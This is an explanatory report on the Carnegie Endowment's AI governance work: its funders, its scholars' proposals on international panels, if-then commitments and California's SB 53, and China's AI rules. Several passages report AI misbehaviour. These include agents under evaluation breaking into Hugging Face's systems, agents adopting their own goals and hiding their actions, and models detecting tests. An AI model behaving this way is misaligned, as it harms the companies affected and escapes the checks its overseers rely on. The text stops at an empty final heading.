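# The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on AI: governance, China and nuclear risk

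## What is the Carnegie Endowment, and who does its AI work?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank in Washington, DC, that studies war, diplomacy and how countries govern themselves. Andrew Carnegie, the Scottish-born steel magnate, founded it in 1910 and gave it $10 million, on terms that let it spend only the income. Its scholars write about most regions of the world and most areas of foreign policy. Artificial intelligence is a fairly recent subject for them, and some now study how governments should regulate it, how China already does, and how it could affect nuclear deterrence.

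Think tank researchers write more for officials than for students or other academics. In *Mission over Model*, Carnegie's senior vice president Dan Baer (2026) recalled that staff used to print reports, leave copies at Senate office buildings and mail others to the Pentagon. Much of that writing pulled together what specialists already knew, and Baer expects AI to speed up or replace a good deal of it. Carnegie's people also brief governments and host Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, held alongside or in place of official diplomacy. Baer says Carnegie has nearly 300 researchers worldwide.

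Many of them work outside Washington. Carnegie opened centres in Beirut in 2006, Brussels in 2007 and New Delhi in 2016. It lost its Moscow centre after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and set up a replacement in Berlin the next year. Carnegie China operated from Beijing for years and is now registered in Singapore, though it still runs dialogues with Tsinghua University and other Chinese partners. Carnegie also has a California office, in Palo Alto. These offices do some of the AI work. The Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) mentions a paper by Raluca Csernatoni of Carnegie Europe on the EU's AI strategy, research at Carnegie India on models for national regulation, and workshops that Carnegie California ran for officials from California, Colorado, Maryland and Utah.

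### The other Carnegie

People often confuse the Endowment, which does research, with the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, a grantmaker that Carnegie set up in 1911, a year after the Endowment. The foundation was called Carnegie Corporation of New York until 9 June 2026. It says it holds about $5 billion and has $220 million to give away this year. It changed its name partly because people took it for a company or thought it gave only in New York, but the new name does little to distinguish it from the Endowment.

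The two institutions are especially easy to confuse on AI and nuclear weapons, because both are active in that area. In September 2025 the foundation awarded $3.2 million to groups studying how AI and other new technologies affect nuclear risk. Its article about the grants, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), gives the foundation's full name in the first sentence but later shortens it to "Carnegie" and calls the researchers "Carnegie grantees". The people it quotes work at RAND, Princeton, the Federation of American Scientists and similar places, and none work at the Endowment.

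The Endowment is separate from Carnegie Corporation of New York, but the foundation has funded it. OpenGrants' database *Grants paid by Carnegie Corporation of New York* lists 52 grants to the Endowment, totaling $16.7 million. The Nuclear Policy Program is among the beneficiaries.

### Who works on AI

Carnegie has no AI department. The work sits in several programmes, each with its own staff and budget.

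The Technology and International Affairs Program is the most obvious home for Carnegie's AI work. Arthur Nelson co-directs the programme, and Jon Bateman, who also writes on disinformation, is one of its better-known scholars. It spent only $2.4 million in the year to June 2025, about 4 per cent of Carnegie's $55.8 million, according to tax-return figures in *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, a profile on the non-profit tracking site Siviq. Visiting scholars also work on AI. Holden Karnofsky, who had overseen grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, came to Carnegie in 2024. In his post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said he planned to study which AI capabilities might raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to catch early signs of them, and what protective measures they require.

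The Asia Program employs Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow who specialises in China's AI industry and the rules that govern it. In the same program, Kenji Kushida covers Japanese technology and Elina Noor covers Southeast Asia. Sheehan and Scott Singer, a fellow in the Technology programme, co-direct the China AI Initiative, which the two programmes run together. Its researchers use Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page. Singer also convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, and Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi has written with him on China's robotics industry. Nick Corvino studies AI and biosecurity, and Zilan Qian holds a second post at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance.

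The Nuclear Policy Program studies how AI could affect deterrence. In 2024, George Perkovich, a vice president, oversaw both this programme and the Technology one, and Toby Dalton was co-director of the nuclear programme. Tong Zhao writes on China's nuclear forces.

Stewart Patrick directs the Global Order and Institutions Program, which deals with the United Nations and other international bodies. It is the smallest of the group, spending $646,000 in the year to June 2025. It covers AI because no existing body governs the technology worldwide. In 2024, Carnegie scholars helped design a UN home for the international scientific assessment of AI risk that Britain had first led.

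All these budgets cover the programmes' other subjects too, so nobody can work out from the tax return what Carnegie spends on AI.

### No institutional positions

Carnegie states in a standard notice on its publications that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues" and that the views expressed are the authors' own. An institutional position is a policy view held by an organisation as a whole. The notice also appears under press releases about Carnegie's president.

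A proposal in a paper by Singer is Singer's own, not Carnegie's, so a newspaper that writes "Carnegie recommends" is wrong. Another Carnegie scholar may argue the opposite a week later, and no one has to reconcile the two. Carnegie also has no political arm, and it reported no lobbying on its tax return for the year to June 2025.

Carnegie's name on a paper still matters under this rule. Baer wrote that for decades the name has been "a mark of quality", a promise of unbiased and rigorous work, and a Senate aide who picks up a paper by someone unfamiliar will surely give it some credit for that reason. Carnegie also chooses whom to hire, whom to invite and which projects to raise money for. A research institution can greatly influence a debate through such choices without taking a position in it, so Carnegie's funding is worth a close look.

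### Who pays

Carnegie took in $57.6 million in the year to June 2025, including $29.1 million from gifts and grants and $25.9 million from investments. ProPublica's *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace* gives a total of $86.8 million for the year before, taken from the earlier return. Carnegie had launched a fundraising campaign that year. It also has net assets of $559 million. Few think tanks have that much, and Carnegie could lose almost any single donor and carry on.

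The largest donors are foundations with no particular stake in AI. Between 2021 and 2024 the Foundation to Promote Open Society gave $13.9 million, the Tavitian Foundation $10.8 million, Carnegie Corporation $7.3 million and the Ford Foundation $6.7 million, according to Grantable's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, which adds up tax filings. The Japanese government paid $7 million towards endowing Perkovich's chair, and the US Department of Energy and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency support the nuclear work.

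Carnegie's donors also include AI companies. Carnegie reports donations in ranges, so the exact amounts are often unknown. The table lists the companies' gifts alongside those of philanthropic funders that paid for AI work or are prominent backers of AI safety.

| Donor | Amount | When | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $550,000–$999,999 | Year to June 2024 | Technology programme and Corporate Circle |
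| OpenAI | $100,000–$249,999 | Year to June 2024 | Technology programme |
| NVIDIA | $25,000–$99,999 | Year to June 2024 | Corporate Circle |
| Open Philanthropy | $597,717 over two years | March 2022 | Sheehan's research on AI governance |
| Open Philanthropy | $443,732 over two years | April 2025 | Sheehan's research on AI governance |
| Tides Foundation | $1,000,000–$1,999,999 | Year to June 2024 | Technology programme |
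| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | $1 million | 2024 | AI policy |
| Packard Foundation | $200,000 | 2025 | AI's effects on democracy |
| Schmidt Futures | $25,000–$99,999 | Year to June 2024 | Asia programme |
| Founders Pledge | $2 million or more | Year to June 2024 | Nuclear programme |
| Longview Philanthropy | $100,000–$249,999 | Year to June 2024 | Nuclear programme |

The Indian arms of Google, Facebook and Microsoft each gave Carnegie India between $25,000 and $99,999 in the year to June 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not appear on that year's donor list.

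Google and OpenAI together gave between $650,000 and $1.25 million that year, or 1 to 2 per cent of the $54.6 million that Carnegie received in contributions. That is small for the whole institution, but not compared with the $2.4 million that its Technology programme spent the following year. Part of Google's money, however, went to the Corporate Circle, a scheme for company donors, and the list does not show how much.

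Funding from safety-minded donors is more concentrated. Open Philanthropy made two grants, totaling just over $1 million, both for Sheehan's project, and filed them under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The 2025 grant came from an open call for proposals on responsible AI governance, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025). Founders Pledge and Longview funded nuclear work. The larger gift, more than $2.5 million from Founders Pledge, supports a project on keeping a war between the United States and Russia or China from escalating to catastrophe. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supported a Track 2 dialogue on AI between Americans and Chinese.

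Under the funding policy on the Carnegie Endowment's *Support Carnegie* page, donors may not approve drafts, pick a project's participants or influence its findings, and Carnegie must refuse money that comes with a quid pro quo. These rules protect findings more than they protect the choice of topics, since a funder who cares about catastrophic AI risk will pay for research on that and leave other subjects to other funders. This need not be sinister, and it happens at every think tank that relies partly on project grants. The amount Carnegie publishes on a topic is therefore poor evidence of how much the topic matters.

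### The change of president and the Anthropic connection

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became Carnegie's tenth president in late 2021. On 15 January 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that he would step down that July after "nearly five years" in the post, which fits a 2021 start but not the 2022 date that some accounts give. He was to return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme.

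On 11 June the Carnegie Endowment (2026) named Avril Haines as his successor, and she took office on 28 September. Haines was US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025, and before that deputy director of the CIA and principal deputy national security adviser to President Obama. She is a lawyer who studied physics as an undergraduate.

Cuéllar was more involved in AI than most heads of foreign-policy institutes. He co-led the California working group whose 2025 report informed SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI developers. Stanford Law School's biography *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar*, from his last months at Carnegie, lists him on the boards of the company Inflection AI and of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. It also lists him as chair of the board of the Hewlett Foundation, which gave Carnegie $4.65 million between 2021 and 2024.

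On 21 January 2026, six days after he announced his departure, Anthropic (2026) reported that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Of his posts, this one bears most directly on Carnegie's independence. The trust is a small body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. It selects members of the company's board of directors and advises the company on increasing the benefits of AI and reducing its risks. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

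Anthropic's announcement described Cuéllar as Carnegie's current president and gave the month he would leave. Carnegie's press release the week before had listed the two Stanford jobs but not Anthropic. Under Carnegie's conflict-of-interest policy, trustees, who included the president, must declare their outside affiliations every year to the chairman of the audit and risk committee. A trustee with a conflict may not vote on the transaction concerned.

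He then gave up his seat on the trust to work for the company. Jeffrey Dastin reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Reuters, 4 August 2026) that Cuéllar would be its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relations with the US government and with other countries where it is expanding.

From 21 January until he left in July, Carnegie's president also helped choose the directors of a leading AI developer, and within five weeks of leaving he was one of that developer's executives. The dates do not show that he influenced any scholar's findings. The California report came out before he joined the trust, but Carnegie's AI papers from the first half of 2026 appeared while its president held a post at a company with a direct interest in their subject, which is relevant to anyone citing them.

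## What has Carnegie proposed for governing AI, and what was adopted?

Carnegie itself takes no positions, but its scholars have made several proposals, mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The international proposals concern who should establish the facts about AI's risks. Governments have since built something close to parts of them, though there is little sign that Carnegie was the cause. The connection to Carnegie is much stronger in California, where legislators named their source.

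### An international panel on AI safety

On 27 October 2023, a few days before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Carnegie published a short plan for a new scientific body. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that sums up climate science for governments. Its seven signatories were Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI; Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Cuéllar; Eric Schmidt; Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND; the political scientist Ian Bremmer; and the historian Philip Zelikow.

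Their panel would regularly assess what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what dangers follow, and estimate when it might reach particular technical milestones. It would help create measures of progress where none had been agreed. It would have no power to regulate. They reasoned that governments need a common set of facts before they can cooperate on much else. Companies hold many of those facts, so the panel would protect their intellectual property to get them to share detailed information.

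The comparison with the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, is weaker than it looks because the proposed AI panel would have lacked the government approval that gives the IPCC its political weight. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for those governments to disown later. Suleyman and colleagues wanted their panel to have as little contact with politics as possible. They left open how to win broad international support and where stable funding would come from. Two of the seven people who proposed the panel also ran companies that it would have assessed.

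### Many institutions instead of one

In 2023 OpenAI's founders suggested something stronger than a panel, an agency for superintelligence along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick thought a single agency unlikely and predicted a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions and agreements that govern one issue with no single body in charge. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, development funds and networks of cities.

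Klein and Patrick argued that AI raises too many different problems for a single group of members to handle. Sharing the benefits with poor countries calls for a group as broad as the UN, while military uses may need a small group of states that trust each other. Technical standards are hard to write without AI companies. Treaties also take years to negotiate and ratify, whereas looser agreements can start sooner.

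Klein and Patrick compared the alternative, a single body for AI, to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets technical standards for flying and audits how countries apply them. Member states are supposed to keep airlines that break the rules out of their airspace. That model works for a single industry, but people use AI in almost every industry. Klein and Patrick therefore preferred to teach existing bodies about AI, so that the World Health Organization would handle AI in health and the aviation agency would handle AI in aircraft.

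An obvious objection to a regime complex is that, without a central authority, some problems are neglected while several institutions work on others at once. A government that dislikes one forum can also turn to another or set up a rival. Klein and Patrick conceded both points. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) had weighed the same choice four years earlier and concluded that much depends on how well a central body is designed. The case for a regime complex is therefore mainly a forecast of what governments will accept, and less an argument about what would govern AI best.

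Carnegie's proposal has held up as a forecast. The UN created a scientific panel and scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva. A separate, smaller group of countries supports the International AI Safety Report. Several jurisdictions have their own laws, and no single body has authority over all of these efforts.

### Two scientific reports

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU had backed a British plan for a report on the science of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's mandate lasted only a year. Carnegie and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop in July 2024 on what should come next, and 24 people signed the resulting paper.

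*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued that no single report could do everything governments wanted. Officials are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but the IPCC takes five to seven years over each round, and a report on AI that took that long would be badly out of date. A narrow focus on advanced AI would also annoy the many countries that care more about access to the technology.

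Their answer was to have two reports. The UN would produce one together with its member states, covering benefits as well as risks, over several years. Independent scientists would write the other at least annually, on advanced AI only. For the second report they considered three hosts and found something wrong with each:

- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had the experience but could not easily include China as an equal.
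- The International Science Council was more inclusive but often depended on project funding.
- The new network of national AI safety institutes was close to the technology but small and untested.

Government involvement has a drawback even in the slower report. Critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach agreement, and Pouget and colleagues acknowledged that the same could happen with AI. They still thought the risk worth taking at the UN, provided the independent report existed alongside the UN one.

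The UN did not take this advice. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They write annual reports that do not prescribe policy, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings. The panel is closer to what Suleyman and colleagues wanted in 2023, although it covers much more than safety.

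Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on risk without winning any extra political support. The first worry looks wrong so far, because the UN scientific panel has been quick and blunt. Its members first met in person in April 2026, and by 1 July they had a preliminary report covering seven areas, from AI science to child safety, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September they issued a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It is still unclear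 whether governments will act on findings they had no part in writing.

The other half of the plan fared better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel. Its writers had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, which is the kind of overlap Pouget and colleagues had hoped for. But the report still has no permanent international home. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat.

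None of this shows that Carnegie's paper had much influence. An article on the OECD's AI site, *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, took up the two-report idea. But The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces the UN panel to an advisory body that Guterres set up in 2023. Diplomats had also already put a panel into draft UN texts when Pouget and colleagues wrote.

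Carnegie had a modest part in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scott Singer was one of 24 people in the writing group, which ranked below the lead writers, chapter leads and core writers. Jane Munga of Carnegie's Africa Program was a senior adviser. Carnegie's website lists the two as the report's authors, which overstates their role.

### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed deciding in advance how to respond if an AI model proves dangerous. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard if a model has a stated dangerous capability. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and in the paper he worked through one example in detail.

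Karnofsky's example is a model that can coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have that expertise, and a model that could stand in for an expert would make it available to anyone. He defined the tripwire, the capability that triggers the commitment, as the ability to give a novice a substantial chance (possibly more than 10 per cent) of building and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice would have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant training.

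To test whether a model has reached a tripwire, developers would ideally give one group of novices the model and another only textbooks and search engines, and see who succeeded, but nobody could run that experiment safely. They could instead set volunteers similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, which is slow and expensive. Usually they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but nobody can be sure about one that does well, so Karnofsky advised leaving a margin and acting before a model clearly has the capability.

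Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from getting that help. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both must not release or keep the model. In practice, it would have to pause development when the warning signs appeared.

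The idea appeals to people who disagree about how close the danger is. Someone who expects the danger soon also expects the safeguards soon, while a sceptic expects the idea to require only some testing. Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary promises would not hold for long against commercial pressure. He also accepted that companies might include an escape clause letting them drop the commitment if a less careful rival was about to overtake them. That is a big loophole in a competitive industry, and his answer to it was eventual regulation.

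Companies took up the idea quickly. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic already had detailed frameworks when Karnofsky wrote, and Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Several also released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is nearly the same as Karnofsky's example, including its safety margin.

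The tests have since become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues also reported that models more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability. Whoever writes the trigger can also set it just beyond what today's models do. Karnofsky (2024) returned in December to the question of which capabilities should count. A critic's post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, imagines the triggers a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive people. The post argues that companies should pause because models have now met those triggers or come close. Few people wrote such triggers in 2020, but the exercise is a fair warning that standards drift easily.

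Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to build on these commitments in about two years. California passed a law drawing on them in one.

### California: from a veto to SB 53

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to regulate frontier models. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), critics had attacked the bill for creating new liability for harm caused by AI, requiring developers to build in a way to shut models down, and requiring cloud companies to check who their customers were. Newsom then asked a group of experts to work out what the state should do instead. Cuéllar led the group with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Singer was a lead writer.

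Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Under the motto "trust but verify", they argued that the state should let developers design the safeguards, since developers know the most about their own models, but should make them disclose what they do and ensure that outsiders can check it. The report's tools include outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. The report did not endorse or oppose any bill. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm FBM, sorted the framework into transparency, oversight, thresholds and public participation.

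Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law that September. It requires large frontier AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The best evidence of the report's influence comes from the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis of *SB 53* (2025) that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and legislators also credited the report's principles in the text of the law. The table matches those principles to the law's clauses and shows what legislators removed before the bill passed.

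| Principle in the report | Clause in SB 53 | What legislators cut or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly; every frontier developer publishes a report with each new model | Public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use; the state gets confidential summaries |
| Outside evaluation | Large developers explain how they use outside evaluators | Compulsory independent audits from 2030 |
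| Whistleblower protection | Employers may not retaliate against staff who handle critical safety risks; large developers provide an anonymous channel | Protection for contractors |
| Incident reporting | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Several kinds of incident that cause no actual harm |
| Thresholds | Rules cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A lower revenue line of $100 million; the attorney general's power to adjust who counts |

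The framework clause is an if-then commitment that leaves much of the "then" unspecified. A company must define the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and describe what it will do about them. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The law does not set the capability thresholds or require a pause when a model crosses one. Companies must follow the framework they have written, but they can change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

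The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report or makes misleading statements. Earlier drafts set the maximum at $10 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest large developer.

Journalists criticised these retreats. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) wrote that the bill had dropped safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), he argued that late amendments left too few workers protected. The committee's list of changes supports him on the whistleblower clause, as it shows that contractors lost protection and that only staff with certain safety duties qualify.

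The legislature is at fault on audits, because the working group had endorsed outside evaluation. But liability was not one of the report's main pillars, so a legislator who followed the report faithfully would still have written a law about disclosure. SB 53 gives people injured by a model no new right to sue its developer. This made the law easier to pass, but it also means that a company can publish everything, follow its own framework, cause serious harm and owe nothing under SB 53.

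Incident reporting is perhaps the weakest part. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the developer would have to report it only if someone was hurt, losses passed $1 billion, or the agent had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that the reporting threshold was much higher than in earlier drafts, and that governments would learn less as a result.

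Singer has since led a follow-up, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include Cuéllar, now at Anthropic. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. It also recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, get fuller information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Audits are also being considered again. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want to make them compulsory.

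Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also wrote that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that both states have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But "inspired" is too strong for New York, where the legislature had already passed the RAISE Act and the bill was awaiting the governor's decision when Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025. California's example may have helped get the bill signed or shaped its final wording.

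### What pacing would require

SB 53 does not limit how fast developers can advance AI. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies, including Amodei, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Three days later Carnegie published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a question-and-answer piece on how pacing could work.

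Anton Leicht began by pointing out that the companies had not settled what would count as going slowly. A limit could apply to what models can do, to how much computing power goes into research, or to how a company divides its resources between running current models and building new ones. Amodei had offered ideas, but Leicht saw little serious response from the rest of the industry.

Someone would then have to check that companies were keeping their commitments. Leicht thought the most obvious choice was Amodei's suggestion of independent evaluators inside each company, with access to its models, logs and internal messages. That goes far beyond SB 53, which does not require even occasional audits. Government agencies could do the job instead, or the companies could inspect each other. Nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI development.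 Singer agreed that companies need ways to prove they are keeping their commitments, but was more cautious than Leicht about what inspectors could establish, because the science of verification is young and nobody yet knows which claims it can confirm.

Leicht's last condition was government support, and he did not expect it soon. Competitors that agree to slow down together may face antitrust problems, so Washington would have to permit the agreement. It would also have to make the agreement binding, because the risk could remain almost as high if a single large developer refused to join. President Trump had shown no interest, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. An agreement would eventually have to include other countries. Beijing had already rejected the idea, though Singer thought it might reconsider if Chinese companies found signs of catastrophic risk in their own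 models.

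## What has Carnegie found about how China governs AI?

The Chinese government dismissed the call for pacing, but it regulates AI far more closely than Washington does. Matt Sheehan, co-director of Carnegie's China AI Initiative, has spent years working out where China's AI rules come from, using a method he calls reverse engineering. He starts with a finished regulation, picks out its terms and requirements, and looks for the earliest place each one appeared, such as a party newspaper, an academic article or a company report. He also interviews people who advised on the drafts.

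*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" to 2017, when the Chinese Communist Party was attacking the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Those apps chose stories to suit each reader, so the party could no longer decide what everybody saw first. This dispute over who chooses the news led to a regulation that reads like technology law.

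### How a worry becomes a rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, drafted the three sets of rules that Sheehan covered.

| Subject | Adopted | What prompted it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | News apps outside the party's editorial control | Platforms adjust lists of hot topics by hand; users may switch recommendations off; companies protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets |
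| "Deep synthesis", or AI-made media | November 2022 | Deepfakes | Providers label content that could mislead, check users' real names and remind them to get consent before editing someone's face or voice |
| Generative AI | July 2023 | ChatGPT | The draft demanded "true and accurate" training data and answers; the final version was much less strict |

All three rely on the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies must file information about algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Companies report what data they used for training and assess the algorithm's security, and the public sees a shortened version of the filing. Some companies have had to file more than five times for a single app, because each algorithm needs its own filing.

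The registry began as a record-keeping tool. In 2023 regulators began accepting filings only once they thought the model was safe enough, which made registration work much like a licence, as Sheehan (2024) described in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. A draft standard that October proposed that less than 4 per cent of each training dataset could be objectionable and that more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts must be acceptable. The sensitive topics included politics and ideology, so judging a model's safety largely meant checking that it would not embarrass the party.

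Sheehan describes how these rules are made as a funnel with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as a new app or a major advance in what models can do. The party's ideology and President Xi Jinping's priorities determine whether it counts as a problem. Academics, journalists and companies then argue about what to do, and finally the ministries write the rule. Ideas often move back up the funnel too. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred outside experts, and the CAC circulates drafts among its own bureaus and other ministries before asking for public comment.

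Sheehan found little sign that Xi shaped the details of AI rules, though many foreigners assume he decides everything himself. This finding rests partly on the fact that state media did not credit Xi with directing the rules. That is an argument from silence, but other evidence supports it. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of how algorithms at two food-delivery companies pushed drivers to run red lights. Advisers who had worked on the draft rule on recommendation algorithms told Sheehan that the article was the reason it gained a clause on workers' pay and rest.

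### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

China's rule on AI-made media took almost four years to develop. In February 2019 an internet user called Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one actress's face with another's. The clip spread immediately and drew complaints about copyright and consent, and within two days he had taken it down and apologised. In April a subcommittee of China's legislature proposed amending the civil code to ban using technology to fabricate someone's likeness. Legislators adopted the changes in June.

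That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and the complaints started again. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued a hurried rule that required labels on false audio and video but left its scope vague. The CAC had also asked an industry alliance to study deepfakes, and the alliance set up a committee that collected examples from companies and worked on ways to detect fakes.

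Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, had reason to worry because its games, streaming services and film studio could all use AI-made content. In a May 2020 report, its research institute argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific word that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in state media. The party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for regulation that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used "deep synthesis".

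Sheehan could not establish how the term got from Tencent's report into the draft. The company may have lobbied for it, or officials may have adopted it without being lobbied. Its adoption may also have backfired on Tencent, because the rule, like the report, defined it broadly enough to cover text and image editing. The CAC and its partners signed the final version on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and were soon writing another rule.

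Carnegie played a very small part in this history. Early Chinese coverage of deepfakes drew heavily on American research, and a 2019 *Beijing Youth Daily* article about Face Change Bro cited a Carnegie video on how countries should deal with deepfakes.

### The rules since 2023

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argued that Chinese AI regulation moves in cycles between control and growth rather than becoming steadily stricter. They said the direction depends on how strong China's leaders think the country's technology and economy are. After ChatGPT appeared, the leaders thought China was behind, and the final generative AI rule was gentler than its draft. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with the best American ones, and China's leaders grew more confident. They promoted AI across the economy and also promised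 new laws.

In 2023 Sheehan expected a draft of a comprehensive national AI law by the end of 2024. China has instead kept adding narrower rules. It now has a system for labelling AI-generated content, and regulators are working on safeguards for AI agents. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 added AI provisions and fines of up to 10 million yuan, according to Longterm Wiki.

A new rule in China covers AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned in February that the draft could be a heavy burden for developers. The draft covered services to the public in mainland China that imitate human personality and conversation, but not products for overseas users (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*).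 The final rule applies to adults as well as children. Just Security, a law and policy site, reported an industry estimate that the market was worth about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in 2025.

Companies changed their products without having to be punished. According to Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup*, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen shut down the feature that let users create their own agents when the rule took effect on 15 July 2026, and Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its version in June. Siskind and Ummettala (2026), critics of Beijing at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, rejected the Chinese approach as a model but thought the United States should ask the same questions about chatbots that can change people's beliefs.

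Jobs could be the next subject of China's AI governance. Sheehan reported in his newsletter piece *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of unemployment had risen sharply over two years, and that the party now worries about both the fear and the unemployment.

### China's AI safety institute

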